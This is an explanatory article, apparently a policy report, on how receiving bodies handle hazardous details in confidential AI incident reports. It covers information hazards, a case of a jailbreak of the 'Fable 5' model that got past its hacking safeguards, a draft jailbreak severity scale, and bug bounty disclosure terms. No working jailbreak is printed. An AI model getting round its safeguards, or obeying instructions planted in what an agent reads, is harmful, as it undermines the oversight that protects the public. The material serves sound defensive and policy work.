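# Handling hazardous technical details in confidential AI incident reports

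## What makes an incident report dangerous to share

A confidential AI incident report describes something that went wrong, or nearly did, with an AI system. A person or company sends it to a receiving body, an organisation that agrees to limit who reads it. The receiving body may be the company that built the system, a government agency or an industry association. Many reports contain nothing a stranger could misuse. But some reports, though collected to prevent harm, contain hazardous details that could help someone cause it: a working jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards), an exploit (a working way to break into software), or model output that would help someone build a weapon.

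Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define incidents as events that caused harm and near misses that could have. They distinguish incidents from flaws, which are conditions that could lead to an incident, such as a weakness that a tester finds before anyone exploits it. Receiving bodies get reports of all three from users, people harmed by the system, employees of AI companies, outside researchers and the companies themselves, sometimes under a legal duty. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommended in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) that companies, individuals and the general public should all be able to report to an independent external body. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes existing government schemes of this kind, called adverse event reporting, for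 medical complications and faulty equipment.

Receiving bodies collect reports either to learn from them or to hold somebody responsible. Wei and Heim note that few systems manage both, because people who expect a fine tend not to report. Learning depends heavily on near misses, and they cite a medical estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. A tester's report of a jailbreak that nobody has yet misused offers the same kind of early warning, but it also contains the jailbreak.

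### Two reasons for secrecy

Keeping an incident report confidential is meant to protect the reporter, who may fear dismissal, a lawsuit or the loss of trade secrets. It is also meant to protect the public from what the report contains.

Aviation has the best-known system for keeping the promise to the reporter. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics have been able to write to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them, pays for the system, but NASA runs it because NASA has no power to punish them. Under the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, the reporter's identity goes on a tear-off strip, which NASA stamps and posts back as a receipt. NASA keeps no copy of the strip unless the report describes an accident or a crime. Staff remove all identifying information before a report enters the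 database but keep the reporter's own narrative, which the FAA values for understanding hazards and human error.

This works because the narrative is harmless. Reading how another crew misread an approach chart makes a pilot safer and makes no reader more dangerous. The programme also leaves out most cases that involve an adversary. According to NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on the programme's first 25 years, its protections do not cover criminal or intentionally unsafe acts. Removing names protects the reporter but leaves the content of the report unchanged.

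*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed that a neutral third party collect AI incidents under non-disclosure agreements and remove the name of the organisation that shared them, so that honest reporting would not damage its reputation. The paper also suggested encryption and passwords for private incidents, but it did not discuss how to handle incidents that remain dangerous to share without the name. Wei and Heim write that sharing safety hazards is critical to learning, while sharing security vulnerabilities, and perhaps cases of AI misuse, carries risks. However, they leave security incidents outside their scope.

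The two promises also differ in who can waive them. A tester can agree to be named, but neither the tester nor the developer can agree on everyone else's behalf to publish a weapons-relevant answer. A company that wants to hide an embarrassing failure has a motive to present a commercial secret as a public danger, so the receiving body should record which reason justifies each cut.

### Information hazards and uplift

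The danger in a report's content is usually called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". A model's confident answer about a weapon falls outside this definition if it is wrong, but often only a specialist can tell. The receiving body may therefore have to show the answer to one more person to find out whether sharing it is hazardous.

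Bostrom distinguishes several forms of information hazard, three of which appear in incident reports. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or, in an AI incident report, the exact wording of a jailbreak. An idea hazard lies in a general notion that a capable reader could develop alone, so a summary of a jailbreak may still give too much away with the wording removed. An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. Attackers have many possible routes and limited time, and Bostrom observes that the more closely defenders focus on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions become to an enemy. An archive of incident reports is a concentrated list of such weaknesses. Clumsy suppression can also backfire, since an adversary may infer that a hidden idea is valuable.

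The harm a particular disclosure could do is usually measured by uplift, which is how much further the information takes an attacker than the tools already available. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain the reasoning behind this measure using "counterfactual possession", the chance that an attacker would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing of it from other attackers. They don't count the chance that another researcher will soon publish the same thing, a popular excuse for publishing, because every researcher could use it. Instead, they ask researchers to choose the rule they would want the whole field to follow.

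A disclosure most helps people who have the skill to apply the knowledge but not to find it. A jailbreak that works by copying and pasting greatly widens that group because it takes almost no skill to apply. Scales for scoring a jailbreak's severity are meant to quantify such judgements, but uplift is still hard to measure. "Anyone could find this online" is a good argument only if an attacker would have known where to look and which of the conflicting accounts to believe. A model that sorts correct facts from wrong ones can therefore give uplift even when each fact is public.

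Shevlane and Dafoe weigh how much disclosure helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. Defenders gain when they did not already know of the problem, when disclosure brings more people to work on it, when a good remedy exists, and when the remedy is easy to distribute. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically, so there is a reasonable case for publishing a flaw once the vendor has had time to act. The case for publishing nuclear engineering details is weak, because a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a better bunker and no later update can take the knowledge back from those who have read it.

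They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which nobody can patch. They cite criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, a trick that works because people trust familiar voices and will go on doing so. Their argument concerns research papers, though, and a jailbreak of a model on a company's own servers looks more like a software flaw, since the company can change a filter for every user at once. But Wei and Heim point out that AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself, so a repair may make a jailbreak fail more often without making it fail every time.

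### One report in five parts

Some parts of an incident report are more dangerous to share than others, as an invented example shows. Suppose a tester writes to a national agency about Larch, an imaginary chat assistant. Larch's safeguards should have blocked a question about a dangerous pathogen, but on 3 March version 4 answered it. The tester explains how the question got through and attaches the answer. Two weeks later, the developer adds a note about the filter it has changed.

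| Part of the report | What is hazardous | For how long | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and date | Little, though before a repair it points attackers to a weak product | Until the repair | Everyone, including people who only count incidents |
| Type of harm | Little in broad terms ("biological"); more if it names the pathogen | A small risk with no clear end | Everyone, in broad terms |
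| Method used | The wording that works, and sometimes the idea behind it | Until every model on which it works has a repair | Safeguard engineers at this developer and at others with the same flaw |
| Model output | Correct content that is hard to find elsewhere | Indefinitely | A few subject experts, and engineers who test the safeguards |
| Fix | What the new filter looks for | As long as the filter is in service | Engineers elsewhere in detail; the agency in outline |

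The method and the output stay dangerous for different lengths of time, so a receiving body that sets one release date for the whole report will set the wrong date for one of them. Once the developer has repaired Larch, the tester's wording may be of only historical interest. It stays dangerous if it also works on a competitor's model, or on a model whose weights people have already downloaded, since no company can force a repair onto those copies. The repair doesn't make the answer about the pathogen any less useful to an attacker.

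An outline of the fix is the safest part of a report to publish, but the details can help an attacker, because knowing how a detector works helps people evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Grover, a model that writes artificial news articles. When its developers used a detector to screen out the articles it could recognise, the remaining articles were harder to detect.

Aviation's routine, applied to the Larch report, would delete the tester's name and leave the method and the answer in the database.

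### Proposals for what a report should contain

Most of the published proposals concentrate on the harmless end of that table. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares three frameworks. The European Commission asks for the exact product, including its serial number and software version. The OECD puts more weight on the setting in which people used the system, its autonomy and the other systems it interacted with. CSET asks for fuller technical documentation. Sidhu and colleagues also drafted a template with fields for dates, model version, intended and actual use, type of harm and suspected causes. It lets reporters mark dates and harm figures as known, estimated or unknown. Their form for initial and follow-up reports has no field for marking a passage as hazardous, so the tester's jailbreak would probably go into a free-text box beside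 material that anyone could read safely.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had between seven and 53 fields. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location. Only three of the systems let reporters stay anonymous. Only one of the 12, the AI Incident Database, gave reporters guidance on child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal merely to hold or send. Longpre and colleagues included such guidance in their own form. A similar instruction for weapons-relevant output, telling reporters to describe it and wait for a secure channel before sending it, would add a line or two.

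Reports on AI agents, which carry out many steps with limited supervision, will need even more detail. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts, recommends collecting message histories, execution logs, connected systems and every read or write to the agent's memory. If an attacker took over the agent by planting instructions in something it read, a complete log will include those instructions. The experts also warned that reports could leak and that attackers could target the reporting infrastructure. How much of the log a receiving body needs depends on whether it wants to document the incident, reproduce it or prove it in court, and the paper says the field has not settled how much is needed.

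*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends dividing the material among redacted public summaries, a confidential annex on threats from a company's own staff, and a technical annex with the prompts and scoring criteria that other developers would need to reproduce a test. It adds that whoever makes the redactions should consider that a misbehaving AI system might be among the readers.

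### Four controls and a conflict

Tiered access, such as the use of separate annexes, gives different groups of readers different versions of the same report. Need-to-know distribution lets people read a passage only if a specific task requires it, whatever their rank or security clearance. A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background check, that a person may receive classified information. Redaction before aggregation removes or generalises the hazardous parts of a report before it is added to a published count or pattern, though even a count can reveal something when few companies report.

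Each of these controls can keep the method and the output from the people who most need them to fix a flaw. An engineer at another company who learns only that Larch had a biological failure in March, since fixed, cannot test whether her own model has the same flaw. She needs the wording to do that, and she may need the answer to check that her filter would catch it. Longpre and colleagues found that eight of the 12 systems had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations. But recipients do not pass reports on by default, and a person who finds a flaw common to many models has to notify each developer separately.

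The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of one airline's inability to warn another about a hazard. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance on the approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone aboard. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same fate at the same place, and United had warned all its own pilots but had no means of warning TWA's.

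United could safely have given its notice to any pilot in the world, but a jailbreak has to be shared more selectively. For biology, *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recommends disclosing information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. To do that with the Larch report, the agency would have to find out which engineers have a model to repair, then get the wording to all of them before it reached anyone else.

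## The Fable 5 jailbreak report of June 2026

In June 2026, a report of a single jailbreak led the US government to restrict access to a leading commercial AI model, which it had never done before. The Treasury Secretary heard about the report two days after the model's release. People who had read the report and people who had only heard about it then disagreed publicly over whether it described anything dangerous.

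Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released two versions of the same underlying model on Tuesday 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few members of Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix software flaws. It released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards intended to block dangerous hacking tasks.

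Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week and found a way past some of those safeguards. For *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) interviewed people on several sides and reconstructed what happened next. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They suggested he take it to Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and he did so the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models.

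On Friday 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and gave it 90 minutes. (The Decoder, a technology news site, counts the 90 minutes from the formal order instead.) In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export-control powers to require government approval before any foreign national, inside or outside the US, could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Simon Willison, a programmer who was running a script that called Fable 5 once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

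The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that the government lifted the export controls on 30 June and users began to regain access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

### Who held which details

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern, and that the government had so far offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Both claims come from Anthropic alone. The government had not disclosed the order when Just Security examined it in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but Bloomberg News obtained a copy and reported the approval requirement and a warning of criminal and civil penalties.

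Anthropic already knew the technique, however. In the same statement, it describes reviewing "a report that we believe is the basis" of the directive and checking the findings against other companies' models. An earlier wording, which Willison copied that night, was "the report". The edit suggests that Anthropic was inferring which document the government had relied on. There may have been more than one report. According to The Decoder, five other companies had reportedly raised concerns too, and *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also refers to jailbreaks by researchers at several companies besides Amazon.

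Officials gave a different account. According to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that the government had told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the jailbreak, and that Amodei said it posed no serious risk and refused to fix it. A source close to Anthropic denied any refusal in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate, Fortune (2026) reported. These accounts cover how hard officials pressed and how Amodei responded, but they don't establish whether anyone gave Anthropic written evidence.

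The Commerce Department gave its fullest account a month later, when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, testified before a House committee. Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing centre for AI models. He did not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised the matter. The letter came only about a day after Jassy's call to Bessent, and Kessler's reported answers do not establish whether CAISI reproduced the jailbreak in that time.

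An Amazon spokesperson told Ma (2026, *'It's not a jailbreak'*) that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share details of those discussions.

The details nevertheless spread quickly. Anthropic's statement of 12 June outlined the technique in a sentence. Anthropic also gave a copy of Amazon's findings to Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, who said Anthropic was not paying her. On 13 June she said publicly that the findings showed defensive security work, not a jailbreak. Two days later she published a longer account, and Fortune (2026) summarized the technique in a news story. Anthropic felt free to outline the technique because it had decided the detail was harmless, while the government was still treating the same finding as a threat to national security.

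Confidentiality also failed to protect the reporter. The press named Amazon and Jassy within days, and one Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched". Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, warned in Ma's article that AI companies might now be less willing to discuss possible vulnerabilities with the government.

### The technical review

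Over the following two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the findings with the government, Amazon and others. It published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic tried the same tasks on less capable models. Many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. By that test, the outputs in the report gave an attacker no uplift.

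Anthropic made the comparison itself, but *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a security expert who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, also thought the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models. The comparison covers only the flaws in the report, which Anthropic describes as minor and already known. It doesn't show what Fable 5 would have produced on harder code with the same bypass, which matters because Anthropic says the underlying model finds and exploits flaws better than any other. The company says the technique reached only routine defensive work. To check that, an outsider would need the technique and a copy of Fable 5 with its original safeguards.

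Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests or answers. It deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within this margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a class of them. Anthropic classifies Amazon's finding as minor, but officials had maintained during the calls of 12 June that it unlocked dangerous capabilities.

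The company trained a new classifier anyway. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. The classifier also causes more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, so outsiders cannot judge whether the added protection justifies it. When the classifier blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the new block therefore hinders attackers very little and mostly inconveniences programmers with harmless requests.

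Anthropic also wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's account of their verdict, which concerns the safeguards in general. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, which is more than Anthropic claimed.

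### Did withholding the details help?

Leaving the technique out of the letter was sensible, because journalists had a copy within days and would have had any working method it contained.

The case that secrecy contained a risk is weaker. Anthropic already had Amazon's findings, so keeping the evidence verbal withheld nothing hazardous from it, and news outlets had reported the gist by 15 June. The public was protected from this jailbreak between 12 June and 1 July because nobody could use Fable 5. If the model had stayed online while the details spread, attackers would have had both the method and a model to use it on, although according to Anthropic's evidence they would have gained nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

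Anthropic, the one company able to repair Fable 5, had checked Amazon's technique by Friday night, so the opposite complaint, that secrecy stopped it from checking the claim against the model, is only partly right. But Anthropic could not check the government's judgement of that technique. It did not know for certain which report officials were relying on, and the letter did not identify the capability they feared. Officials could have told it both without revealing the hazardous detail to anyone new. If other companies had found different ways past the safeguards, the secrecy was more harmful, because Anthropic would have needed those reports to repair the model.

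A fuller exchange might not have changed the outcome. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Trust had already suffered when Anthropic gave more organizations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. According to Politico's reporting, as relayed by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, officials were also "unmoved by Amodei's arguments" on the Friday because they felt that Amazon's findings were proof enough.

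CNAS blames the lack of a standing process. It wants CAISI and the NSA to receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test them on models from across the industry. The two agencies would then rate the severity, coordinate who in government is told, and authorise public disclosure in the least risky form. In June, the published comparison with other models came after the order. Under the CNAS proposal, people outside the developer would run such a comparison before any order was issued.

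### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Developers and governments had no common measure of how bad a jailbreak is. In early July, Anthropic published an early draft of one, the four-axis Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

| Axis | What it measures | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far a successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0: nothing new | 4: expert-level output, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
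| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | 0: a single vulnerability | Many different targets or attacks |
| Ease of weaponisation | The effort needed to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | 0: months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Full score: public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

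Capability gain measures whether the output helps people who already know how to hack, while ease of weaponisation depends on whether the user must be good at handling AI models. A jailbreak that produces many wrong answers among the right ones scores lower on capability gain, because the attacker must work out which are right. Discoverability also has a middle score for techniques that professional testers would find with a standard effort, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

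The scorer adds the four scores, and the total places the jailbreak at one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. Mitchell reports that, in Anthropic's examples, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a demonstration of SQL injection, a standard attack on databases, rates CJS-0 when it comes from common tutorials.

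If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the scorer may raise the calculated level but never lower it. The draft suggests raising it when a single output is dangerous enough to require a response on its own, when a fix is unlikely soon, or when combining the jailbreak with other open findings makes it worse.

Based on Anthropic's test results, Amazon's finding would score zero for capability gain, which would keep it at CJS-0. An official who believed the finding gave attackers a new capability would score it higher. The scale doesn't settle that disagreement, but it narrows it to whether an attacker could get the same result with existing tools, which people can test.

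### Log4Shell, then and now

Anthropic illustrates the zero-gain rule with a hypothetical case in which someone jailbreaks a model to make it find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021.

In the versions set in December 2021, Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find Log4Shell. The jailbreak therefore gives an attacker something unavailable elsewhere, so capability gain is above zero and the scorer goes on to the other axes. A technique that finds only this flaw would score zero for breadth, and the total could look too low for a flaw in so much of the world's software. The scorer could use the power to raise the level to correct this, since the draft's example of a dangerous single output is a new critical vulnerability in widely deployed software.

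In the present-day version, the model does the same thing, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell. The capability gain is therefore zero, so scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

A rating is therefore valid only for the date it was made. A receiving body that files jailbreak reports by CJS level should record which tools and models the scorer used for comparison, or later readers will not know whether the level still holds. The moving baseline could also hide a shared weakness. Suppose one jailbreak works on equally capable models from four developers. If each developer counts the other three models as available tools, each can report no capability gain, even though an attacker can use all four.

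### When secrecy lowers the score

Suppose two jailbreaks score the same on the first three axes, but someone has posted one on a public forum, while a trusted tester has reported the other only to the developer. The posted one gets the full score for discoverability and the private one gets zero, so secrecy alone can put the private one at a lower level.

This is a reasonable guide to urgency, since a developer whose engineers can deal with only one jailbreak tonight should start with the one on the forum. But giving the private technique a zero implies that it couldn't leak or occur to anyone else before the repair.

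Assuming that a jailbreak won't leak before it is repaired can substantially understate the expected harm. As a rough example, suppose publication would raise a jailbreak's rating by one level, and each level means five times the expected harm. With a one-in-ten chance of a leak before the repair, the expected harm is 1.4 times what the private rating implies (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5). With an even chance, it is three times. Treating the chance of a leak as zero is a fair approximation when a handful of people hold the technique and the developer can repair the jailbreak within days, but a poor one when several companies and government departments hold it or the repair will take months.

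The technique in the Amazon report would have failed this test. Its gist went from Amazon's researchers to the national press in under a week, through people who each had a reason to describe it. If several companies did find their own ways past the safeguards in the same few days, Amazon's silence would have done little to stop others from finding the same one. The draft is also unclear about how to score techniques like this. It gives the full score to a technique that is easy enough to find and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, but a simple technique in a private report fits both descriptions.

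If a receiving body let more people read reports of jailbreaks because they were rated low, it would remove the secrecy that had earned them that rating. It would be safer to score each jailbreak twice, once as things stand and once as if the technique were public. The first score would determine how fast the developer has to act, and the second how closely to guard the report. The draft leaves room for this, since it allows scorers to raise a level when they think the calculation understates the risk.

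CNAS proposes a rival set of axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Depth is whether the jailbreak keeps working beyond a single exchange, in longer conversations and agents' work. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, rated in steps from one sophisticated team, through less capable groups sharing methods, to open publication. The diffusion scale also separates publishing a technique from publishing the exact prompt, which matches Bostrom's distinction between idea hazards and data hazards. A secret jailbreak would also rate low on this scale, but a scorer could record that it had begun to spread.

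### Developers scoring their own models

Developers benefit from low scores because a jailbreak rated CJS-0 gives a government little reason to demand a recall. In June, a recall left Anthropic without its most powerful public model for more than two weeks. The newsletter Resilient Cyber raises this objection, comparing AI companies' ownership of the scale to software vendors running the system that rates their own flaws. Its writer would prefer to move the work to a body such as OWASP, a software security organisation developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, and discloses being a founding member of that project.

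A developer's interest could most obviously influence the capability gain score, because a zero ends the process. Whoever scores it chooses the comparison models and decides whether their output is equivalent.

However, the scale is published, so a tester, a rival company or CAISI can score the same jailbreak, and a developer that reports a lower level has to explain which axis accounts for the difference. The ban on lowering a calculated level also stops a developer from calculating a CJS-3 and then reporting a lower level. These points are valid, but an outsider can't score capability gain from a summary. They need to run the technique itself on the jailbroken model and on the comparison models, so independent scoring depends on someone outside the company having the hazardous detail. In June, Moussouris could assess Amazon's findings because Anthropic chose to show them to her.

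Even an honest score would leave out factors that affect how serious a jailbreak is. Resilient Cyber points to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the long-standing scale for software flaws that Anthropic's draft draws on. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS. Practitioners had complained for years that it ignores whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed. Similarly, a jailbreak that is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot could be an emergency in an agent with access to a company's live systems.

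When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic made several voluntary commitments to the US government. When it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will quickly investigate, notify the appropriate officials, and share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them independently. It will show government partners its threat intelligence reports before publication and take part in a new federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It also opened a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks, and is setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

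The commitment to notify sets no deadline and does not define "significant". The CJS scale is the natural candidate for a threshold, but as drafted it would give some of its lowest ratings to jailbreaks that trusted testers report privately. Officials are least likely to hear about these jailbreaks from anyone else.

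## Jailbreak reports from outside researchers

Amazon reported its Fable 5 jailbreak to Anthropic and the White House within the same week. An independent researcher who finds a way to get biological-weapons help from a model may not be free to do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders for such findings through bug bounty programmes, but participants must first sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which requires them to keep what they find secret.

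### What researchers agree to

OpenAI's programme covers biology. According to OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), published on 9 July, the company doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 and turned a temporary contest into an ongoing private programme. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted "will sign a NDA". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, on the contest that opened in April, states the agreement's scope: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Completions are the model's answers. This wording covers a researcher's failed attempts and emails with OpenAI as well as anything dangerous, and it sets no end date.

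Anthropic's bug bounty covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In spring 2025 the company offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of safeguards it had not yet released (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). It then moved the invited testers to a new programme for Claude Opus 4. Participants agree not to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent" (quoted in Barton-Cooper and Gleave, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, 2026).

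After the government forced Fable 5 offline, Anthropic opened a separate programme on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, for cyber jailbreaks of that model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, its terms are much looser.

| | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, CBRN | Anthropic, cyber (Fable 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| NDA | Yes | Yes | No |
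| Publication | Only with consent | Only with consent, even after a fix | Once the researcher has coordinated the timing with Anthropic |
| Warning another developer | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |
| Top reward | $50,000 | $25,000 in 2025 | None |

Much depends on what "coordinated" means. Anthropic also runs a security bounty for bugs in its code and infrastructure. In the May 2026 rules, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and promises never to stop them reporting similar flaws to other organisations. But it also asks them to tell nobody about a flaw "until you have received written confirmation from us", and sets no deadline for confirming. If Anthropic handles cyber jailbreaks the same way, even a researcher who has signed nothing could have to wait indefinitely before telling anyone about one.

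### The objections

Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety non-profit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. Both have found universal jailbreaks, so the rules they criticise apply to people in their own field.

They object most strongly to the lack of a time limit. Software researchers traditionally kept a flaw private for a few months while the vendor fixed it, and could warn other affected companies in the meantime. Under Anthropic's CBRN rule, researchers must stay silent even after the flaw is fixed. Policymakers and the public therefore cannot find out how often testers break a model's safeguards or how quickly the developer responds.

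The agreements may also bar participants from warning anyone else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in one place that the agreements prevent disclosure to governments or other developers, and in another that disclosure to a second developer is legally ambiguous. The stricter reading fits the quoted wording better, since a rival's safety team and a government agency are both "outside of the Program". A researcher who finds that a jailbreak works on two companies' models would have to ask the first company for permission to warn its competitor, or take the legal risk.

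Developers decide for themselves how serious a finding is, using criteria that the researcher cannot see, and they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. Gleave reports that even FAR.AI, which has contacts at most of these companies, finds that they dispute severity, decide when to make repairs and guarantee nothing. He and Barton-Cooper want developers to publish their criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. A developer's leadership would have to sign off on overruling the expert, and the decision would appear in published statistics. Anthropic's draft severity scale is a start, but it covers only hacking.

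Researchers who don't take part in the bounties have fewer options. Where Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) have vulnerability programmes, they exclude jailbreaks from them. Google's reason is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could flag a bad answer but could not explain the method that produced it or follow what happened next.

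xAI did have an email address for safety reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, attaching screenshots of several harmful answers. One showed that the model would give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and he had redacted it. He received an automated reply and nothing more. The redaction kept the worst material out of an ordinary inbox, and xAI could have asked for the rest through a safer channel if anyone had followed up.

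Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain such silences, because recording a danger creates evidence that the company knew about it. They have no evidence that this happened at xAI, and the silence there could just as well mean that nobody was reading the inbox.

The claim that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere safe to send a CBRN jailbreak is slightly too strong. Since May 2025, Anthropic has accepted reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people find on social media and other public forums. Its security rules also give an email address for jailbreaks and ask for enough detail to reproduce them. But jailbreaks are out of scope for the security bounty, and it is unclear whether Anthropic's other commitments, which include a reply within three business days and protection from legal action, apply to people who email them.

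### The case for the agreements

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that NDAs address a serious risk. Anyone with an account who reads a working jailbreak can paste it into a chat window and use it until the developer repairs the model. A software flaw is usually harder to exploit, because the reader has to write an exploit and then find a machine that its owner hasn't updated.

A weapons-relevant answer stays dangerous after the jailbreak is fixed, so it should stay confidential permanently, and "even resolved ones" is a sensible phrase if it refers to outputs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened up its cyber programme because the government had just shut down the company's model, and the timing supports them. Another explanation for Anthropic's two sets of terms is that an exploit loses most of its value once people patch the software it attacks, whereas there is no equivalent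 patch for a pathogen.

A jailbreak prompt should stay private even after the developer has fixed its own model if the prompt still works on a competitor's model or works again after some rewording. But the affected competitor needs to see it.

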